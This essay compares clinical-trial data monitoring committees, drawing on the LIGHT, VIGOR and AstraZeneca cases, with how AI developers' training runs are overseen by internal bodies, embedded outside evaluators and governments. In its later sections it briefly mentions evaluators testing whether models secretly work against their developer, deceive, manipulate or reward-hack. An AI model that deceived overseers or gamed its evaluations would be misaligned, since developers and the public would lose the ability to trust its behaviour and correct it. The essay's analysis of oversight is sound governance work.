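Financial interests are the most obvious conflict. A member who owns shares in the sponsor gains if the drug succeeds, and one who hopes for consulting work has a reason to please the sponsor. The FDA draft treats any financial interest that the trial's result could substantially affect as a potential conflict. Members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their pay for serving on the committee.

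The same rule covers the sponsor's direct competitors. A member who advises a rival company might be too quick to see harm, and she would also learn things that the rival could use. Experts often sit on several committees, so the FDA wants each charter to include a way to find out whether members also monitor trials of the same, a related or a competing product. The draft doesn't forbid members from monitoring such trials. Someone who monitors two similar drugs may be the first to recognise a side effect they share, although confidentiality limits what she can tell either committee.

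Strong opinions can distort a member's judgement even when no money is involved. A professor who has argued for 20 years that a drug works may find reasons to dismiss the deaths it causes. The FDA calls this an intellectual conflict of interest and says people with known strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable as members. This rule is hard to apply because most experts have an opinion. If the CAST heart trial had excluded everyone who expected the drugs to work, its committee would have known little about heart rhythm. It seems reasonable to accept people who expect a certain result and exclude those whose reputations depend on it. NINR, the US government's nursing research institute, also lists joint publication or collaboration as a potential conflict, which is much easier to check than an opinion.

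The last conflict is inherent in the role, because the sponsor chooses and pays the members. The sponsor also generally vets them for other conflicts and may write the first draft of their charter. The FDA accepts this arrangement but wants the charter to set out how members can join or leave and how the sponsor can disband the committee, including how the FDA will learn the reasons. These terms make it awkward for the sponsor to dismiss a troublesome committee halfway through a trial.

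Inker (2026), in *Data Safety Monitoring Boards and the Case for Publishing Negative Results*, discusses how few formal ways there are to learn committee work and how often sponsors look for experienced members. A member who wants to be invited onto more committees may not want a reputation for stopping trials. On the other hand, a sponsor with a good drug has a reason to choose a committee that regulators and doctors respect.

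### What independence is for

The FDA considers a committee independent if its members have no other role in designing or running the trial and no important financial or professional ties to the people who do. It favors independence for four reasons. Independence keeps the sponsor's interests from influencing the committee, and it makes members more objective, so the trial's conclusions are more likely to be valid. It also lets the sponsor change the trial in response to outside news without introducing bias, and it can protect the sponsor from a conflict of interest by keeping the sponsor from knowing the results.

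The last two reasons explain why a sponsor should want to stay ignorant. Suppose another company's trial shows that drugs of this type take two years to work, not one. A sponsor that hasn't seen its own results can extend its trial. If its executives already knew that the drug was narrowly failing after one year, nobody could tell whether they were responding to the other trial or trying to rescue their own, and regulators might discount the result. Ignorance also makes life easier for the executives. Someone who knows that a drug is failing can't lawfully sell her shares or easily answer an investor's questions without misleading him or revealing the secret.

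The draft also says that defining independence "too narrowly and rigidly" may exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have probably worked with others in their field at some point. This is a serious problem for rare diseases, where most experts may have helped the only company developing a treatment. The rule on money covers ongoing relationships, so a researcher whose consulting ended years ago might still qualify.

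Some experts advise companies without keeping the money. Steven Nissen, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who led the diet drug trial, consults for many drug companies but has them pay his fees directly to charity, according to the disclosures in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016). He was not on that trial's monitoring committee, but a committee member could do the same, though it wouldn't remove an intellectual conflict.

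The FDA lets the sponsor's staff and the trial's investigators talk to the committee within limits. The charter can restrict which data they see, which sessions they attend, what they discuss, and whether they take part as observers or consultants. The committee then gets most of their knowledge without giving them a say in the recommendation.

### How the firewall works

A firewall is a set of rules that keeps the interim comparison between treatments away from everyone who could misuse it. A committee meeting usually has an open session and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor, the investigators and sometimes FDA staff can discuss how fast patients are joining, how many are dropping out and whether clinics are sending their data on time. The sponsor can also share news from other trials. Only the committee members and the statistician who prepared the figures stay for the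 closed session, where they compare the treatment groups.

The committee's written reports and minutes have the same two parts. Labelling the groups A and B doesn't make a comparison safe to share. If one group has far more nausea, for example, it is probably the one taking the drug. The FDA treats coded results as unblinded.

The statistician who prepares the closed report is not a member of the committee, which has its own voting statistician. The FDA thinks a trial is best protected when the report-writer comes from outside the sponsor and takes no part in discussing changes to the trial. But an outsider may not know the trial well. A statistician who doesn't realise that one clinic reports deaths late, as some did in CAST, could give the committee a misleading count. The FDA therefore wants the report-writer to have plenty of time with the data and to know the trial's design thoroughly.

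After the closed session, the committee gives the sponsor its recommendation. If nothing needs to change, the report can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. If the committee wants a change, it should release only the data the sponsor needs to make a decision. The FDA can ask for the closed minutes after the trial ends, so members have good reason to record their thinking carefully.

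Even a one-sentence recommendation from the committee reveals something about the interim results. In the invented heart trial with the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule, the sponsor could infer from a recommendation to continue after 300 deaths that the drug's lead was probably below 42 deaths. A firewall can still keep the actual figures from spreading, though it can't prevent this kind of inference.

### The diet drug that seemed to protect the heart

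Contrave combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion, to help people lose weight. It slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate in early trials, and the FDA refused to approve it in 2011 because of the possible danger to the heart. The agency then required a safety trial, LIGHT, which randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese people to Contrave or a placebo. Its primary outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease.

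The trial was to continue until 378 patients had suffered one of these events. To avoid keeping a useful drug off the market for years, the FDA agreed to consider approval after about a quarter of the events. At that point, the data had to rule out a doubling of risk, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio had to be below 2.0. By the end of the trial, Contrave's makers had to rule out a 40% increase. The monitoring committee could stop the trial for benefit or harm after half or three quarters of the events, using O'Brien–Fleming boundaries.

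This plan required an exception to the firewall, because Orexigen, the company that developed Contrave, needed the early results for its application. A small team at Orexigen would see them, and everyone else would stay blinded. The steering committee, the monitoring committee and Orexigen all helped write a plan to keep the results strictly secret.

In November 2013, the monitoring committee gave Orexigen the first results. The placebo group had 59 events and the Contrave group had 35, a hazard ratio of 0.59. Contrave, which people had feared would damage the heart, seemed to cut the risk by 41%.

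The finding was weaker than it looked. The gap was 24 events, which gives a z of about 2.5 by the rough formula used earlier. At that point, an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule would have required a gap of about 42, although a Pocock-type rule would have required only 23. Much of the apparent benefit was in cardiovascular deaths, with 19 on placebo and 5 on Contrave. Nissen and colleagues later found that nearly all of this difference came from patients who had stopped taking their pills, 12 of whom died in the placebo group and 1 in the Contrave group. The drug is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference in deaths.

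PharmaLive's *Orexigen CEO Pledged To Keep Data Secret, But Not From Himself* reports that Orexigen's chief executive, Michael Narachi, insisted on seeing the early results of the LIGHT trial, unlike the heads of several larger companies in similar positions. More than 100 people inside and outside the company eventually saw them. When the FDA approved Contrave in September 2014, it objected that far too many people knew the results. It ruled that LIGHT could no longer serve as the final proof of safety and that Orexigen would have to run a second trial. The Medicine Maker's *Premature Revelation* reports that the FDA still encouraged the company to finish LIGHT, but called the early data "far too unreliable" to support any further conclusion about the drug's effect on the heart.

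On 3 March 2015, Orexigen made the results public anyway, in a filing with the US financial regulator about a new patent. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk and relied on the interim data. Pink Sheet's *Orexigen Sheds LIGHT On Potential CV Benefit For Contrave* reports that it gave Contrave an extra seven years of protection. Orexigen's shares rose 32% that day, according to Citeline's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*. John Jenkins, director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the data "unreliable" and "misleading", and BioPharma Dive reports that he raised the possibility of fines and of proceedings to withdraw the drug.

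By coincidence, the trial's statisticians finished the planned halfway analysis on the same day. The benefit had nearly gone:

| Data | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.90) |
| Second quarter alone | 43 | 55 | About 1.3, from the counts |
| First half | 102 | 90 | 0.88 (99.7% interval 0.57 to 1.34) |
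| All data when the trial ended (64%) | 124 | 119 | 0.95 (99.7% interval 0.65 to 1.38) |

Results from the second quarter alone favoured placebo. Nissen said nobody could be certain whether the earlier results had been luck or the drug caused long-term harm, according to NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015). Luck is the simpler explanation, since a drug with no effect would quite often produce a split of 43 to 55.

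Nissen and his colleagues had pleaded with Orexigen not to publish the early results. The steering committee concluded that it could not complete the trial as intended, and on 12 May 2015 it recommended ending the trial. Orexigen and Takeda, the larger company that had taken over as sponsor, agreed, but after six weeks of negotiations their announcement left out the halfway data. The trial's leaders published the figures themselves because patients were taking Contrave, mistakenly believing that it protected their hearts. BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015) reports that Orexigen's shares fell 14%.

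TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* describes a disagreement over whether the trial had to end. Nissen argued that it did, because patients could now leave the trial and get the drug from their own doctors, and doctors would hesitate to give anyone a placebo after reading about a 41% reduction in risk. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, and Bruce Psaty thought the researchers could have published the halfway results and carried on. Their suggestion has some appeal, because the halfway results put the drug's benefit back in doubt, and that doubt justifies giving some patients a placebo. But the FDA had already demanded a second trial, so finishing the first would have been expensive and settled less.

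Sharfstein and Psaty were much harsher about Orexigen. The Hospitalist's *Research improprieties, misleading claims* summarises their view that the company treated the investigators unfairly, ignored the monitoring committee and defied the FDA. LIGHT ruled out a doubling of risk, but not the 40% increase the FDA most wanted to know about. A replacement trial would cost about $200 million, according to a news report cited by Drug Discovery and Development. DecenTrialz's *Effect of Naltrexone Hydrochloride ER and Bupropion Hydrochloride ER Combination* lists an even later heart-safety trial of Contrave, run by a different company, as recruiting.

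The monitoring committee seems to have done its job. It had the support of an independent statistical centre, and its chair, Thomas Fleming, had co-invented the boundary it used. Fleming and Nissen had originally proposed approving drugs on early results like these, so both had a stake in showing that the process worked. The FDA's rule on strong opinions wouldn't cover this, because their views were about the process, not Contrave. But the damaging conflict was at the sponsor, whose executives stood to gain a patent and a higher share price once they knew about a valuable surprise. The committee had no power to stop them from acting on it. AI developers are in the same position as those executives from the start.

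### A chair with shares in the sponsor

The VIGOR trial led to questions about the monitoring committee itself. Merck ran the trial to compare its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The company hoped to show that rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers and other serious stomach problems, and it caused about half as many.

In November 1999, however, the committee saw that 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or developed serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. By the rough formula, z was about 3.5, which would have crossed even the strict Haybittle–Peto boundary if the trial had set one for heart problems. The committee let the trial continue and asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart results. National Public Radio reported in 2006 that the committee's chair and his wife had owned more than $70,000 of Merck shares,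 and that he had agreed to a paid consulting contract with the company shortly before the trial ended.

The committee had reasonable grounds for continuing. The trial had no placebo group, so members couldn't tell whether rofecoxib was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it, as aspirin does. Rofecoxib also had a real benefit for the stomach, and the FDA's current draft allows a committee to measure a harm more precisely when a benefit is emerging. But the final count was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole gap, far more than aspirin prevents. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed that the drug itself raised the risk.

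Because of the chair's financial ties, outsiders can't easily tell an honest mistake from a biased one. The ties don't prove that he judged the data wrongly, and he was only one member of the committee. Under the FDA's draft, he should have had neither the shares nor the contract while he served.

### A committee that contradicted its sponsor

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing illness with symptoms in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases up to 17 February. The trial's monitoring committee had seen more recent cases, and it complained in a letter to the company and US health officials that these put the vaccine's effectiveness between 69% and 74%. Within a day, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a government agency supporting the trial,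 made the committee's concern public. On 25 March, AstraZeneca announced a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases.

AstraZeneca replied that it had used the cutoff date planned for its interim analysis. That is normally good practice, and the final figure was higher than the committee's range. Still, the company knew that newer, less favorable data existed, and its announcement should have said so. None of the figures would have changed the case for using the vaccine, but the dispute did not help public confidence in it.

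The committee could act quickly because the US government had set it up to oversee several Covid-19 vaccine trials. When it disagreed with AstraZeneca, it could go to officials who had the authority to speak publicly. The people running LIGHT could only plead with Orexigen until the results were out.

### Proposals for reform

Few reliable figures exist on how often committee members have conflicts of interest or feel pressure from a sponsor. Minutes of closed sessions and members' financial disclosures usually stay private, so the public learns mainly about the cases that go wrong. Nissen told TCTMD that the breakdown in LIGHT was the first of its kind. Two diabetes drugs, saxagliptin and alogliptin, had come to market on early safety results without a similar leak. That is mildly reassuring about leaks, but it is not evidence about whether members quietly soften their advice.

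The most direct remedy for appointment by the sponsor is to have a regulator or public research agency choose the committee's members and pay them from a fee charged to the company. The AstraZeneca committee shows that government appointment can work, at least in an emergency. But public bodies have interests too. The government that appointed that committee was spending heavily on vaccines and badly wanted them to succeed, and an agency that appoints hundreds of committees might keep choosing the same uncontroversial people.

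Sharfstein suggested a narrower change for trials like LIGHT, in which the investigators would give early results directly to the FDA without showing them to the company. The company then could not misuse them as Orexigen did. It would have to apply for approval without knowing its own results, which is awkward but probably workable if the FDA needs only to know whether they meet a limit set in advance. Caffrey's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study* notes another option from Sharfstein and Psaty's editorial, which is that the FDA could insist on complete safety data before approval if other companies behaved as Orexigen did. That would delay useful drugs for patients, and approval for careful companies, because of another company's breach.

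A member also needs protection from lawsuits, which could come from the company's investors if they lose money after she recommends stopping a trial, or from patients injured after she recommends continuing it. In 2017, Fleming, DeMets and colleagues included indemnity, a promise by the sponsor to cover such legal costs, in their list of good practices. The promise is most useful if it also covers a member whose advice the sponsor disliked.

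They also called for better training, and the FDA strongly encourages sponsors to consider what members need to learn before their first meeting. Training would widen the pool of people who can serve, so sponsors would rely less on the same experienced members. It would be better if universities or public agencies provided the training, because members need to learn how to disagree with sponsors, and a course run by the sponsor would be a poor place to learn that.

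None of these reforms seems close. Comments on the FDA's draft addressed conflicts of interest, among other subjects, according to Hayes (2024), in *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*, but the draft still wasn't final in August 2026. On 2 November, the US National Institutes of Health proposed updating its 1998 monitoring policy. According to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, the new version would cover all the clinical research the agency supports, with closer monitoring for riskier studies, and the agency would have to approve each study's monitoring plan before work with participants begins. This would give a public body some control over monitoring from the start, but only in studies with public support. The policy would not have covered LIGHT and VIGOR, which drug companies paid for.

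## Conflicts of interest inside AI developers, and outside judges

In a drug trial, a firewall is meant to keep the sponsor's executives from seeing interim results. AI developers have no equivalent. The executives who learn that a model has an unexpected ability are also responsible for the company's revenue, and the staff who advise them usually own shares in it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders examine their work during training. Some of these outsiders depend less on the company's money than members of a data monitoring committee depend on a trial sponsor's, but they have much less influence over what happens next.

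### What a developer gains from a surprise

A new ability can attract customers and investors and put a company ahead of its rivals. Staff gain too, because AI companies pay them partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares at a $500 billion valuation. An engineer who recommends a long hold may therefore reduce her own wealth. This conflict doesn't make her dishonest, but under the FDA's draft it would keep her off a monitoring committee.

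The threat of losing shares can also keep people quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they wouldn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported it. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Anthropic promises in its scaling policy not to use such agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also acknowledges in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

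A developer can also benefit from an ability before anyone outside knows about it, by using the model for its own research. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of both figures. If they are right, Anthropic would slow to about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI in its research.

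A hold on internal use can hurt a company more than a delayed release. Either way the company loses sales, but a hold also stops its researchers from using the model to build the next one.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how a company can present a close call in a reassuring way. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

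Data like these are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's own estimate of the recent trend, 1.9 times the earlier rate, had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording matched the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty, which readers needed to know about.

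A developer's judgement of its own model can affect whether outsiders review that judgement. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

### Why a company might play up a danger

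A company can also gain by making a model sound more dangerous than it is. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because people might misuse it, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Customers can take a claim that a model is too dangerous to release as a sign that it is powerful, so Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was effective advertising as well as a warning.

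Warnings can also lead to rules that hinder rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into passing rules that suited it. Anthropic has continued to ask for rules. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from the company to a UK Parliament committee, mentions an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a limit could stop rivals from catching up with a leading company. But it would also restrict Anthropic, which has recently been speeding up a lot, so it is hard to infer the company's motives from the proposal.

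A company's warning is more believable if the company gives something up by making it. OpenAI gave up weeks of training when it held back Astra, which would be a lot to sacrifice for publicity. Letting outsiders repeat the tests is better still, because then nobody has to guess at the company's motives.

During a development run, a company usually gains most by using the model and saying little about it, so it is tempted to hide an unexpected ability. The temptation to exaggerate the ability tends to come later, when the company has something to sell. An outsider who first hears of the ability in the launch announcement has missed the period when the company had the most reason to keep quiet.

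### Who decides now

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do about training and release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Founders normally have more money at stake than anyone else in a company. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the two executives' decisions afterward.

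The Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to a disinterested overseer. Its trustees own no shares in the company, and Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers the company picks. Staff must also brief the trustees regularly, including on training and capability evaluations.

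These powers are useful, but they mostly concern reports that come out every three to six months. The policy doesn't specify how quickly a surprising test result must reach the trustees, and a run could end before the next briefing. The policy also gives them no power to halt a run, so they would have to persuade the executives or work through the directors they have chosen.

Anthropic relies on its own staff as a further check. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. It would be hard to mislead that many well-informed colleagues, but nearly all of them presumably own shares and so have a financial interest in the company's success.

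At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that this committee could require safeguards and stop releases. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it at the time, and it had four members. On paper it is stronger than a DMC, which can only recommend. But the agreement emphasises releases, whereas OpenAI's hardest decisions in 2026 were about training and internal use. The Foundation also has a financial stake in the company, of which it held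 about 26% after the restructuring.

Google leaves these decisions to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 version of its framework listed several, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation. Its parent company, Alphabet, has an ordinary board that answers to shareholders. But Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it may depend less on any one model than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

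### METR inside Anthropic

METR's researchers now have what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Six of them get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

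Anthropic compares these researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, which makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave.

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic shows the value and the limits of its access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. This allowed them to estimate research speed, which outsiders had only been able to guess.

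However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

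The chair of the UK Parliament's business and science committee, Liam Byrne, then asked about the redactions. White replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial reason is believable, but the refusal means that even a parliament has to trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

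METR has few financial ties to the companies it assesses. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it takes no money from AI companies or from the staff of leading developers. It does use large amounts of free computing, which AI companies provide as tokens. It depends more on access to the companies, which can stop working with it if they dislike its reports.

In early 2026, METR studied the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and let each company withdraw without any public notice. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admits that it needed good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the study's design and made it slower to dispute redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

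The researchers also know many of the people they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude relatives, partners and housemates of its staff, but not friends. The field is so small that excluding friends too would probably leave no reviewers, though reviewers could at least disclose their closest ties.

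### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November the company announced a narrower programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
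| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Can test relevant checkpoints and set its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

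Access to checkpoints and training records is an improvement, because outside testers have often seen only the final model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. However, the four assessments concentrate on misbehaviour and safeguards rather than on finding unexpected abilities.

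Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

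An employee may be the first to notice an unlisted ability, but a worried engineer is less likely to mention it to an outsider if the company will hear about the conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

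Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish its results on such models, so the public wouldn't learn from Transluce about any surprising ability it found in one. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take concerns directly to it. OpenAI's programme also allows for delays before publication, which are reasonable when a report describes a weakness that the company hasn't yet fixed.

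Goodfire looks more like a contractor than a judge, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest that no DMC member could have.

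### How the outsiders compare with a DMC

| | DMC | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The sponsor or the trial's steering committee | Anthropic; the Trust must approve reviewers for formal reviews of Risk Reports | OpenAI, which also vets individuals at Transluce |
| Who pays them? | The sponsor | Donors; METR gets free tokens | Not OpenAI, for METR and Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
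| What do they see during the trial or run? | All interim results by treatment group, which the sponsor doesn't see | Much of what Anthropic's risk staff see | Selected models, checkpoints and records |
| Can they recommend a halt? | **Yes**, as a central part of the job | In their reports, but with no known formal role in the decision | In their reports or, for Transluce, to a board committee |
| Can they publish? | Normally not during the trial | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions and possible delays; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |

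The outsiders publish more openly than a DMC, and METR and Transluce are also more financially independent of the organizations they assess. A DMC usually works confidentially and is paid by the trial's sponsor, but its charter guarantees it a say while the trial is still running. An embedded assessor can do excellent work but publish it two months after the run has ended, too late to affect the run.

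Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Anthropic and OpenAI could fix this problem without giving assessors more access, by asking them for a recommendation before resuming a paused run and replying to it in writing.

### Governments as judges and customers

Governments seem the obvious judges of AI companies, and they have powers that assessors such as METR lack. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a directive from the US government, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Evaluates Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

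But a government may want the ability for itself. Any spy agency would like a model that finds software flaws or identifies anonymous writers. The US National Security Agency reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Somebody stole the tool, hackers published it in 2017, and within weeks other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

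The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software security flaws, which includes both agencies that defend networks and agencies that break into them. This is a sensible model for dual-use AI abilities because it represents opposing interests, but its weakness is that all the participants work for the same government.

Governments also press companies to loosen their restrictions. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. An official who wants a stronger model for the armed forces has much the same conflict of interest as an executive who wants one to sell. After the cryptography discoveries, the agency that had kept EternalBlue asked developers to pause their research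 and sought early access to significant findings. It may well have been right about the danger, but it was likely to benefit from seeing the results first.

Governments also have ties to the outside assessors. METR's supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute, and METR has a contract with the European AI Office. This money makes METR less dependent on developers, but it is another interest that readers should know about. A committee that assesses an ability that is useful to states should include some members not appointed by any government, preferably from more than one country.

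### Would an independent committee work?

Common objections are that a committee would be too slow, that too few outsiders are qualified, that secrets would leak, and that the company could ignore its advice.

Staff or an automatic monitor can start a hold without waiting for the committee, which matters because a model can do harm in minutes. The committee can then advise on whether to end the hold. Outside review can be slow. METR took eleven weeks to study Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of a Risk Report 30 days to comment. But outsiders who already have laptops and know the systems could probably give useful advice within days. The committee would need a deadline, because if its advice took months, staff would learn to avoid calling anything a hold.

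The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Companies can outbid a nonprofit for staff, and Anthropic concedes that no well-established organisations exist for reviewing its reports. METR is already working for the public inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the same few people judge every developer, they may miss the same things at each one.

The members of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee (DMC) rely on a statistician to analyse the data and use their own judgement to interpret the results. An AI committee could likewise rely on METR or a similar group to gather the evidence. Its members could include a security specialist, a biologist, a statistician and someone who has served on a DMC, and most of them would not need experience training models. Anthropic already works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, so the pool of outside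 experts extends beyond the few groups that specialise in testing AI.

Leaks are also a danger. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that staff had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It also limits what its own staff know. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Unreleased models are at the most restricted end, where only the researchers directly involved know about them and refer to them by codenames.

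Outsiders add less to this danger than it may seem. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, so six more readers would add no more than 3%. Evaluators who work on the company's devices also keep the data off their own systems. The remaining worry is that someone who has seen one company's secrets will join a rival. OpenAI's protocols address this with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

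The last and strongest objection is Gyges's, that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. The usual reply is that a drug trial's data monitoring committee also only makes recommendations, and sponsors nearly always follow them. But sponsors follow them because a company that overrules its committee will later need approval from the FDA, which can ask for the committee's minutes, and because doctors may refuse to enrol patients. Even with these pressures, the committee in the LIGHT trial couldn't stop Orexigen from publishing early results.

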